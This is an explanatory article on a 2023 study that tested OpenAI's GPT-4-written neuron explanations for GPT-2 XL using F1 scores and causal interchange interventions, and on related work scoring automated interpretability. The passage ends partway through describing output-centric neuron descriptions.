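# Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons: Huang, Geiger and colleagues' test of automated neuron descriptions

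## What did OpenAI's neuron explanations claim, and how were they scored?

In May 2023, OpenAI published a short description, such as "days of the week", for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small language model. GPT-4, a much larger model, wrote the descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether they were accurate. Errors were common even among the descriptions that OpenAI's own method scored highest. The neurons did not activate on about a third of the test words and phrases that their descriptions covered, and about half of the words that activated them fell outside the descriptions. On most tasks, changing neurons selected by their descriptions affected the model's output about as much as changing randomly chosen ones. Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger, Karel D'Oosterlinck, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts, all affiliated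 with Stanford University, posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2023 and published it that December in the proceedings of the BlackboxNLP workshop in Singapore.

### Neurons, activations and feed-forward layers

GPT-2 XL takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Each token is represented by a long list of numbers, which passes through 48 layers. Each layer adjusts the list in two stages. The attention stage brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" can reflect whether the sentence is about rivers or money. The feed-forward stage, also called an MLP, then works on each token's list separately.

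The neurons are in the model's feed-forward layers. For each token, the model computes a number for every neuron, called its activation. It multiplies the incoming numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function that pushes negative values towards zero. A neuron might have an activation of 7 on "Tuesday" and 0 on "table". Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing. Each of the 48 layers has 6,400 neurons, for a total of 307,200 (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*).

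Training adjusts a model's weights until it predicts text well, and what each neuron comes to respond to is a by-product. Researchers want to know what the neurons respond to because a model's answers don't always show how it reached them. OpenAI gave the example that it might be hard to tell from the output alone whether a model relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. Good descriptions of a model's parts could also help engineers edit it, since changing how a model handles dates, for example, requires knowing where it handles them.

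People have inspected neurons by hand for years, but this is too slow for large models. At five minutes per neuron, a person would need about 25,600 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work, to inspect every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has only 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI wanted a method that would work on models with tens or hundreds of billions. It also saw the project as a first step in a larger plan to have AI systems do part of the research on AI safety.

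### How GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) use one model to explain neurons in another, then check each explanation by using it to make predictions. Their method has three steps.

In the first step, the researchers run text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token. Lee and colleagues report 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data, each 64 tokens long; *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000. For each neuron, GPT-4 receives five of the excerpts that activate it most strongly, as a list of tokens and their activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reviews scoring methods of this kind, negative activations first become zero and the rest become whole numbers from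 0 to 10. GPT-4 then writes the explanation, a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to.

In the second step, simulation, GPT-4 receives the phrase and some new text, but none of the neuron's activations, and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token. The third step scores the explanation by computing the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. This score, also called the GPT-4 score, is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together, around 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

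To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose a neuron has the activations below on a six-token text, and GPT-4 has to predict them first from the phrase "days of the week" and then from "verbs".

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "verbs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| me | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| or | 0 | 0 | 0 |
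| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The real activations average 2 and the first set of predictions averages 3. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each token's differences from these two averages and add up the six products, which gives 72. We then divide by the square root of 56 × 108, where 56 and 108 are the sums of the squared differences for the activations and the predictions. The result is about 0.93. The same calculation for "verbs" gives about −0.29. The first score is high even though the real neuron fired half as strongly on Friday as on Monday and the predictions were the same for both days. Correlation also ignores overall size, so predictions of 4 for both days would have scored 0.93 too.

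The score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation. GPT-4 can lower the score by misreading a good explanation, or raise it by guessing well from a vague one. Bills and colleagues therefore checked that people tended to prefer the explanations that scored well. They also compared the correlation score with one that takes more computation, which replaces the neuron's values inside the running model. The simulation needed the probabilities behind GPT-4's answers, which OpenAI did not make available to its customers, so Lee and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 as their simulator. Scores from different groups are therefore not strictly comparable.

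Researchers still use this procedure, though they have moved on from the models OpenAI built it for. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores explanations in four ways, one of which uses the same predictions from 0 to 10 and the same correlation but replaces GPT-4 with Google's Gemini Flash.

### The ten texts behind each score

The choice of text for the simulation matters a great deal. A random sample tests whether an explanation holds across the text the model meets, but most neurons fire so rarely that a small sample may not include any text that activates them. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000 (again an invented figure), there is only about a 3% chance that it fires anywhere in five random excerpts totaling 320 tokens. If it does not fire, the real activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined.

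OpenAI scored each explanation on ten texts, five on which the neuron fires strongly and five drawn at random. The scores that Huang and colleagues relied on come from this top-and-random set. The strong texts ensure that there is some activation to predict, and the random ones lower the score of any explanation that predicts the neuron fires everywhere.

Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and there may be no short phrase that covers everything such a neuron does. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes the texts that strongly activate a polysemantic neuron as a mixture, with a distinct concept behind each part. Polysemanticity seems to be common. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues found that the neurons it examined in a small language model fired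 on about 3.6 identifiable patterns. A neuron's strongest activations may come mostly from one of its patterns, so the top-and-random set gives a rough idea of how well the method would do if polysemanticity were not a problem.

That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is a more favourable test than random text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied almost the same protocol to a different kind of unit. It treats random text as the true test if the sample is large enough, but uses the mixed set because 640 tokens are too few. Its scores were much lower on random text alone, which matched OpenAI's experience.

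### How many explanations scored well

OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure but only about 0.6% of the total. They drew their test sample of 300 from this group.

OpenAI was fairly careful in describing what a score of 0.8 means, saying that, according to GPT-4, such explanations "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". This claim covers the texts on which a neuron fires hardest. It does not cover weaker activations or imply that a neuron labelled "days of the week" fires on every day of the week. A reader who sees only the label will probably assume that the explanation covers more.

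The typical explanation scored far below 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 in layer 10, and scores generally fell in deeper layers. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 explain randomly chosen neurons using OpenAI's original instructions, the average correlation was 0.12, though they used the weaker simulator. They also tried four simpler ways of showing the activations to the explaining model. These improved scores when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations but made no significant difference overall when GPT-4 did, so clumsy formatting does not seem to explain GPT-4's low scores.

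### OpenAI's own caveats

OpenAI called the explanations imperfect in the first lines of its announcement, which also said that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did, and the technique worked less well on larger models, the ones OpenAI ultimately wanted to understand. OpenAI also thought that most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations were not very interesting.

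OpenAI warned that a neuron might be highly polysemantic, or might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. In either case, a better explainer would not help much if it still had to produce a short phrase. In their contributions statement, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation could do very badly on text unlike the text used to find it, because the method finds correlations between text and activations without looking for the mechanism behind them. Suppose that a neuron responds to capitalised words after "on", and that in the excerpts these words all happen to be days of the week. The explanation "days of the week" would score well on those excerpts but miss the neuron's response to "Broadway" in "on Broadway". OpenAI added that its explanations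 cover only what activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects on the rest of the model.

OpenAI released the explanations, scores and code, hoping that others would improve on the results. It had already found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own explanation, then revised the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

### Faithful explanations, and information a model uses

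An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model works. Huang and colleagues worried mainly about explanations that seem plausible to a reader but aren't faithful, because people would base safety assessments, bias checks and edits on them.

The study by Lee and colleagues suggests that an explanation can look right to a careful reader and still be of limited help in predicting what the neuron does. Five of the study's authors rated explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' activations on OpenAI's website, without knowing which instructions had produced which explanation. They considered only neurons that had scored above 0.35 with OpenAI. The explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the original instructions averaged 4.37, but for neurons of the same class, predictions from such explanations had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the real activations. The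 comparison is loose, since the predictions came from GPT-3.5 and may have been poor even when the explanations were good.

Predicting a neuron's activations also cannot show whether the model uses the information that the neuron encodes. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) drew this distinction between encoding and use in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. A neuron encodes the year in a sentence if one can read the year off its activations, but the model uses that neuron for years only if changing its value changes what the model predicts about them. A neuron could fire on every year and on nothing else, yet have no effect on the later layers.

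Antverg and Belinkov found that the information multilingual BERT encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same. This language model represents each word with 768 numbers per layer, and they ranked those numbers by their importance for grammatical properties such as tense, across nine languages. Two of their ranking methods relied on a probe, a small separate classifier that learns to identify the property from the numbers. The third compared each number's average value between groups such as past-tense and present-tense words. The third method did not stand out when the top-ranked numbers were used to help a probe identify the property. But when Antverg and Belinkov altered the top-ranked numbers inside the model and observed its predictions, the third method's numbers captured more of the information the model used than those from the other two.

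The GPT-4 score measures only how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, so it is evidence about what the neuron encodes but not about how the model uses it. Huang and colleagues test both. In the observational mode, they check whether the neuron activates on all the strings its explanation covers and no others. In the intervention mode, they set the neuron to the value it takes on a different input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies.

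## Do the neurons fire where the explanations say they should?

To test whether a neuron fires on what an explanation describes, Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a set of strings, because a language model processes only text. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" contains every way of writing one of those four years, including "the year before 2002". Since this set is infinite, they test a finite sample, such as "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003".

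Under this definition, an explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero for every string in the set and for no others. The test therefore needs strings from outside the set, and Huang and colleagues suggest "pizza" and "$5.75" for this example.

### Precision, recall and F1

A Type I error is a string that the explanation covers but that does not make the neuron fire. A Type II error is a string that makes the neuron fire but that the explanation does not cover. The table shows both for an invented neuron with the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003".

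| String | Covered by the explanation? | Does the neuron fire? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 2001 | Yes | No | Type I error |
| 2002 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 2003 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| pizza | No | Yes | Type II error |
| $5.75 | No | Yes | Type II error |

Type I errors lower precision and Type II errors lower recall:

Precision = covered strings on which the neuron fires ÷ all covered strings

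Recall = covered strings on which the neuron fires ÷ all strings on which the neuron fires

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The invented neuron fires on three of the four covered strings, for a precision of 0.75. It fires on five strings in total, three of them covered, for a recall of 0.6. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two, so an explanation cannot get a high F1 score just by covering nearly every string.

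### How Huang and colleagues built the test

Huang and colleagues drew their 300 explanations at random from those with a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8. For each, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers, then wrote a sentence containing each. For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "vital" and "ignore". These sentences test for Type I errors. If a phrase spans several tokens, the test uses the highest activation among them, so the neuron only has to fire on one of them.

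To look for Type II errors, Huang and colleagues searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire, then asked GPT-3.5 which of them the explanation covers. One prompt, for the explanation "color-related words", lists 20 words. Some are colors, such as "green" and "silver", but others include "middle", "opened", "grandchildren" and "north". GPT-3.5 picked only five of the 20 as related to color.

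The researchers then checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, because GPT-3.5 does not receive the individual letters in a token as input. For these explanations, they used a simple program to decide which strings matched. They also removed incorrect sentences and those where the explanation was too vague to tell whether the sentence fit. As a baseline, they paired the same explanations with randomly chosen neurons.

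### What the test found

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. The random pairings had an F1 score of 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contain information about their neurons. But a person who relied on one of these explanations would often be wrong about when the neuron fires, even though they were the best-scoring 0.6% of the explanations.

Some Type I errors are hard to predict from the explanation. A neuron explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another. A neuron for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

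One neuron labelled "days of the week" depended on the word "on". It consistently fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and its Type I errors involved days that did not follow "on". OpenAI had warned about this kind of mistake.

Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in an adjective and its opposite, such as a pandemic having a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations had a similar distribution for both versions, so it seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with Type II errors and found at least six cases involving opposites, including a neuron for "below" that fired on "above". In most cases, however, the neuron fired on text that was unrelated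 to the explanation but still formed a coherent concept, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations and might represent a concept together, even if each neuron is unreliable alone. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, which adds up the neurons' activations, each multiplied by a learned weight, plus a constant, and counts a total above zero as firing. They compared groups of neurons with the most similar explanations to randomly chosen groups.

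| Neurons used | F1, chosen by explanation | F1, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2, with probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Huang and colleagues take the shrinking lead as a sign that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. The shrinking lead also means that, with 16 neurons and some training data, the explanations hardly help in choosing which neurons to use. Even the higher figures are less impressive than they look, because a probe that always predicted firing would have an F1 score of 0.67 if half the test strings were covered.

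### How a high GPT-4 score can hide these errors

A GPT-4 score can miss Type I errors because it is based on only five strong texts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The five strong texts all contain "2000", so the simulated activations match the real ones. The mistake shows up only if one of the ten texts contains "2001".

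If one random text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation could get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't fire on half of what the explanation covers. The observational test would include "2001" as often as "2000", so the explanation's precision would be 0.50.

This calculation leaves out the five strong texts. A text that mentions 2000 is more likely than a random one to also mention 2001, so the real chance of catching this error is higher than 0.5%. The argument works better for concepts whose members rarely appear together, such as the names of two unrelated artists. The GPT-4 score can also miss Type II errors if the other things that activate the neuron are rare in random text and do not produce its strongest activations.

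The research group EleutherAI made a similar criticism in 2024, while working on sparse autoencoder features. These are directions in a model's activations, found by a separately trained network in the hope that each will represent one concept more cleanly than a neuron does. EleutherAI considered a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but predictions based on it could still correlate well with the real activations, because random text contains few examples that would reveal the mistake. EleutherAI also had a language model write ten examples from each of 300 explanations, and for a significant fraction of the explanations, the examples did not activate the feature.

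Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the methods used to score explanations. They started with correct labels showing which inputs contain a concept, then damaged the labels and checked whether each method's score fell. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they roughly doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the explanation were too broad. A method passed only if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both tests.

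F1 and ordinary correlation on randomly sampled inputs passed, but correlation on a top-and-random set failed. When Oikarinen and colleagues added the extra labels to real neurons, the top-and-random correlation fell for only about 60% of them, versus more than 99% for the other two methods. They conclude that oversampling strong activations makes the correlation behave more like recall, and that this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among explanations with high GPT-4 scores.

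Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how high a predictor could score without using the explanation. Chen sampled 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, where the average GPT-4 score was 0.160. OpenAI's file for each neuron starts with the five texts that activate it most strongly. A rule that predicts firing on every token of those five texts, and none elsewhere, averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4's predictions on 287 of the 400 neurons.

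The result shows that a simulator can gain a good deal by telling strong texts from random ones, without finding the right word in them. It does not show that GPT-4 took this shortcut, because Chen devised the rule after looking at the data and GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts. The content of the explanations still mattered. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, averaged 0.197 as the simulator with the real explanations and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them. The shortcut is also unlikely to account for scores above 0.8, since even a rule that used each text's true average activation averaged only 0.288.

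The choice of texts also adds noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeatedly scored explanations of sparse autoencoder features, with a new random draw of texts each time. Its measure of consistency is 1 if all the variation comes from lasting differences between features and about 0 if none of it does. For simulation scores, it was −0.02 in one model and −0.05 in the other. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. The average score across features was fairly stable, so looking only at averages could hide the problem. Rewording the explanations while keeping the texts fixed made little difference, with consistency of 0.86 and 0.93.

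If OpenAI's scores are similarly noisy, the top 0.6% would include some explanations that scored well partly because their ten texts happened to suit them, and these would do worse on new text. This might explain part of the gap between the GPT-4 scores and the F1 scores. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used other models and features, and because the neuron fires strongly on half of OpenAI's texts, which should reduce the role of chance.

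### How fair is the F1 test?

Huang and colleagues hold the explanations to a stricter standard than OpenAI did, because they count any activation above zero, while OpenAI's claim concerned only the strongest activations. OpenAI rounded activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 before giving them to GPT-4, so any below a twentieth of the maximum would have become 0. If a neuron fires strongly on "blue" and barely on "middle", both count equally towards recall. Some of the Type II errors may therefore be weak activations that OpenAI never claimed to explain. This does not account for the errors on the neuron for small changes, whose activations on the opposite words were high.

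A threshold of zero is lenient for precision, because even the faintest activation on a covered string counts as a success. A higher threshold could only lower the precision of 0.64. About a third of the covered strings still produced no activation.

Precision and recall also depend on how one samples the strings. In the prompt about color, each word appears once, and five of the 20 are related to color. If the neuron fires on "blue" much more often than on "grandchildren", counting every occurrence would give a higher recall. If "2000" appears nine times as often as "2001" in ordinary text, the neuron that fires only on "2000" would have a precision of 90% there, but only 50% in the test. The 90% figure is more useful for predicting the neuron's behavior on typical text, and the 50% figure for deciding whether the label is right.

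This relates to the objection to top-and-random sets, because Huang and colleagues' test set is not a random sample of text either. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against tests that rely only on generated text. Such tests usually treat all other text as if it lacked the concept, which favors explanations that are too narrow. But they recommend a possible remedy, which is Huang and colleagues' combination of precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text. Oikarinen and colleagues' evidence for F1 comes from a somewhat different version, which counts only a neuron's top few percent of activations as firing. They also compared metrics on neurons whose correct explanations they knew, and there ordinary correlation separated correct explanations from incorrect ones better than F1 did. They suggest that reducing activations to "fires" or "does not fire" loses useful information.

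Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) also criticize the test in *FADE*. They consider sets of 5 to 20 generated examples small, and they think tests focused on particular words are poorly suited to abstract concepts. They also point out that a neuron can represent a concept when its activation drops, which a test for positive values would miss.

Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the GPT-4 score. This is weak evidence against the GPT-4 score, because all 300 explanations scored at least 0.8, and a correlation within such a narrow range is little guide to how an explanation that scores 0.2 differs from one that scores 0.9. With 300 explanations, −0.1 is also hard to distinguish from zero. Over a wider range of scores, EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of two other tests, in which a model must recognize activating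 texts or correctly marked tokens.

Puri and colleagues' own results avoid both the single threshold and the narrow range. Their purity score measures whether a neuron's strong activations are exclusive to the described concept, and combines precision and recall at every threshold. They applied it to published descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 XL. Many descriptions had low purity despite high simulation scores. The 10% with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the full sample on two other measures and had worse purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model that wrote the descriptions, which its developers had trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. GPT-4 had no such training when it explained GPT-2 XL, so the decline in purity may not apply to GPT-4's explanations. The result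 still supports Huang and colleagues' view that an explanation can have a high simulation score and many Type II errors.

### Would a newer explainer do better?

No one seems to have published a rerun of the F1 test with a newer model writing the explanations. The closest is *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five descriptions for each of a selection of GPT-2 XL neurons. The researchers then generated text from each description and measured how often the neuron's activation was higher on that text than on ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance. The best description for each neuron averaged 0.85, and all five together averaged 0.65. When the researchers swapped in descriptions of other neurons, these figures fell to 0.65 and 0.52.

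These results suggest that the descriptions fit their neurons to some extent, but the results cannot replace the F1 test. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of measure favors descriptions that are too narrow. For example, "Tuesday" could score very well as a description of a neuron that fires on every day of the week and on several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* gives each neuron several explanations and revises them after checking how well they predict the neuron's activations. Revision raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. However, the study covered newer models and did not measure F1.

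Stronger explainers seem to help. Puri and colleagues had six models describe the same kind of sparse autoencoder features, and average purity rose from 0.35 with the smallest Llama model to 0.73 with GPT-4o. The cheaper GPT-4o mini did almost as well, at 0.70. The texts shown to the explainer matter too. EleutherAI found that explanations based only on the strongest activations, as OpenAI's were, tended to be too narrow, and that explanations based on a sample from the whole range held up better on weaker activations.

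## Do the neurons affect what the model does with the concept?

In their second test, Huang and colleagues change the values of neurons while GPT-2 XL is running and measure the effect on its output. They treat the explanation "years" as a claim that the neuron is a causal mediator of years. A mediator is an intermediate step through which a cause has its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure mediates the drug's effect. Here the cause is the year in the prompt, the effect is the model's answer, and the neuron is the proposed mediator.

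### Swapping a neuron's value between two prompts

The test requires a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, so that a wrong answer after swapping neuron values must come from the swap. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers first run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the values of the chosen neurons. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is" with those neurons set to the recorded values and everything else computed as usual. If the neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024 or gives an unrelated word, the neurons do not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

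This procedure is called an interchange intervention. The prompt the model is answering is called the base, and the prompt that supplies the neurons' values is called the source. An interchange intervention tests for one particular new answer, which the model is unlikely to give by accident when many answers are possible. Setting the neurons to zero and checking whether the answers get worse would be simpler, but it would show only that the neurons matter for something.

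Huang and colleagues state the condition formally. For a neuron *a*, a base *b* and a source *s*, it is:

τ(M<sub>a←z</sub>(b)) = τ(M(s)), where z is the value of *a* in M(s)

M(s) is everything the model computes when it reads the source. M<sub>a←z</sub>(b) is everything it computes when it reads the base with neuron *a* held at the value z. The function τ extracts the behavior of interest, here the year the model gives next. The model must answer the base prompt as if it were the source prompt, even though only the neuron's value has changed. The explanation is correct for the task if this holds for every pair of prompts. The same condition applies to a group of neurons if the researchers swap all their values at once.

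Few neurons could meet such a strict condition, so the researchers measure how often it holds. Their metric, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model gives the expected answer after the swap.

IIA@K extends this to compare ways of choosing neurons. Each method ranks the neurons in a layer by how likely they are to represent the concept, and the researchers swap the top K percent, with K ranging from 1 to 100. In GPT-2 XL, K = 1 means 64 neurons per layer and K = 25 means 1,600. At K = 100, every method selects the whole layer, so the choice of method no longer matters.

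### The twelve tasks

Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, which together cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. They wrote two tasks for each concept because neurons with the same explanation may have different functions. For example, a neuron in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer might help compare two numbers.

| Concept | Share of explanations | One task | Another task |
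|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometers (2 → 3.2) | Say whether one year came before or after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Give the past tense (play → played) | Continue correctly after a verb with or without an object |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital (Canada → Ottawa) | Name a landmark's city (CN Tower → Toronto) |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose a pronoun (Alice → she) | Name the state a governor led (Kay Ivey → Alabama) |
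| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a verb's tense (last night → played) | Name the next day (Wednesday → Thursday) |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose a matching verb (trees → were) | Choose a matching pronoun (cats → they) |

For each task, the researchers inserted each of at least 30 strings into a fixed sentence and checked that GPT-2 XL completed each version correctly. They then randomly formed 256 pairs of these sentences, each with a base and a source. If the base is about the capital of Canada and the source is about the capital of France, a successful swap makes the model output Paris as the capital of Canada.

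In layers 1 to 24, Huang and colleagues swapped values at the tokens that express the concept, such as "Canada". In later layers, they swapped them at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They chose these positions based on earlier research into how feed-forward layers process information, rather than trying every position and reporting the best result.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues compared the neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations with two baselines. One selected neurons at random, and the other favored neurons whose activations were high on the concept's tokens and low on other tokens in the test prompts. The random baseline is especially important for tasks with few possible answers. If a task has two equally common answers, about half of random pairs of inputs share the same answer, so a swap that changes nothing would have an IIA of about 50%.

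### What the swaps did

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about the same causal effect as randomly chosen ones. The explanations did better than chance only on numbers, and the activation-based ranking did far better than both methods across the tasks, including numbers. Huang and colleagues conclude that an engineer who used GPT-4's explanations to decide which weights to edit would do about as well by picking neurons at random.

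The IIA rose as the researchers swapped more neurons, and swapping all of them had an effect on every task. The effect was strongest in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, it appeared only when they swapped several consecutive layers together.

In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept, still 1,280 neurons, accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior as predicted. OpenAI had written a separate explanation for each neuron, so this result is a problem even for an explanation that describes its neuron's activations perfectly.

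### How much this counts against the explanations

OpenAI warned that the explanations leave out neurons' effects, and gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron could be signaling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. The explanation "periods" would be accurate in either case. Huang and colleagues therefore test a stronger claim than the one OpenAI made.

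However, model editing and safety assessment depend on the stronger claim that the neurons influence what the model does. The test is unfair as a judgment of OpenAI's stated claim, but reasonable for checking whether people can use the explanations for these purposes.

Another objection is that the test pooled different explanations. "Numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity" both counted as explanations about numbers. Pooling can help the explanations pass, because a group of neurons can have an effect that no single neuron has. But a neuron that responds only to two-digit numbers may be useless for comparing the years 1935 and 1937, and that would not make its explanation wrong.

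The ranking also had to use many weak explanations. On average, only about 35 explanations per layer, on all subjects combined, have a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8. The smallest groups tested contained 1% of the neurons, or 64 per layer, so in an average layer even these groups must have included neurons with lower-scoring explanations. The paper's abstract says that "even the most confident explanations" have little to no causal efficacy, but the experiment is better evidence about OpenAI's explanations in general than about the best of them.

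The rarer concepts had too few relevant explanations to fill the groups. About 0.1% of explanations concern plurals, or roughly six neurons per layer if they are evenly spread. A group of 64 would then consist mostly of neurons whose explanations do not mention plurals, and would probably not do much better than a random group. Numbers, the one concept on which the explanations beat chance, also had the most explanations. The results for verbs and locations are more damaging to the explanations, because an average layer has over 500 neurons with explanations about verbs and about 250 with explanations about locations.

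Testing a dozen tasks also cannot rule out that the neurons matter for some other task. Huang and colleagues accept that each failed task only reduces confidence in an explanation, though they say a single successful task would be strong evidence for it.

The activation-based ranking partly answers this objection. It found groups of neurons that did affect the same twelve tasks, so the tasks could reveal a causal effect, and the explanations failed to identify the neurons responsible. The comparison somewhat favors the activation-based ranking, because it used activations on the test prompts themselves and GPT-4 did not. But on most tasks the explanations did no better than random selection.

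### OpenAI's ablation score

OpenAI's costlier alternative to the correlation score, called ablation scoring, is also a causal test. Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Ablation scoring replaces a neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 predicts from the explanation, and measures how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

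Ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] ÷ E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on a text x, the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. m(x, n = s(x)) is the output when the neuron n is set to the values GPT-4 predicts, and m(x, n = μ) is the output when n is fixed at its average value. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. The formula averages it over the tokens in each text, and E averages the result over texts.

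Suppose fixing a neuron at its average changes the output by 0.05, while using GPT-4's predicted activations changes it by 0.02. The ablation score is 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the model behaves exactly as it does with the real activations. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than the average, and a negative score means they are worse.

This score measures whether an explanation predicts a neuron's activations well enough to preserve the neuron's effect, but not whether that effect has anything to do with the concept. Suppose a neuron fires on years and its only effect is to make a comma more likely. GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations perfectly from the explanation "years", and the ablation score would be 1. But giving the neuron its value for 2000 would not make the model answer 2001, so the explanation would fail the interchange intervention.

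The ablation score also divides by the size of the change a neuron causes, so a neuron with a tiny influence on the output can score as highly as one with a large influence. Ablation scoring is still stricter than correlation in one useful way, because prediction errors count for more where they alter the output. But an engineer could not have told from a good ablation score which neurons to edit, which is what Huang and colleagues wanted to know.

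### Describing what a neuron does to the output

If explanations based on what activates a neuron are a poor guide to its effects, one remedy is to base them on the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried this on several newer models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this study and the 2023 paper. The study covers neurons and sparse autoencoder features, but the neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct are the closest comparison to OpenAI's work. The researchers sampled 2,560 of that model's neurons, 80 from each of its 32 layers.

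They compared three main ways of describing a neuron. In each, the smaller OpenAI model GPT-4o mini looks at some evidence and writes the description:

- **MaxAct** uses the five texts that activate the neuron most strongly, and is close to OpenAI's original method.
- **VocabProj** uses the neuron's output weights, the numbers that determine what it adds to the model's running calculation when it fires. Multiplying these by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final layer into word predictions gives a value for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer sees the 50 tokens that the neuron promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most.
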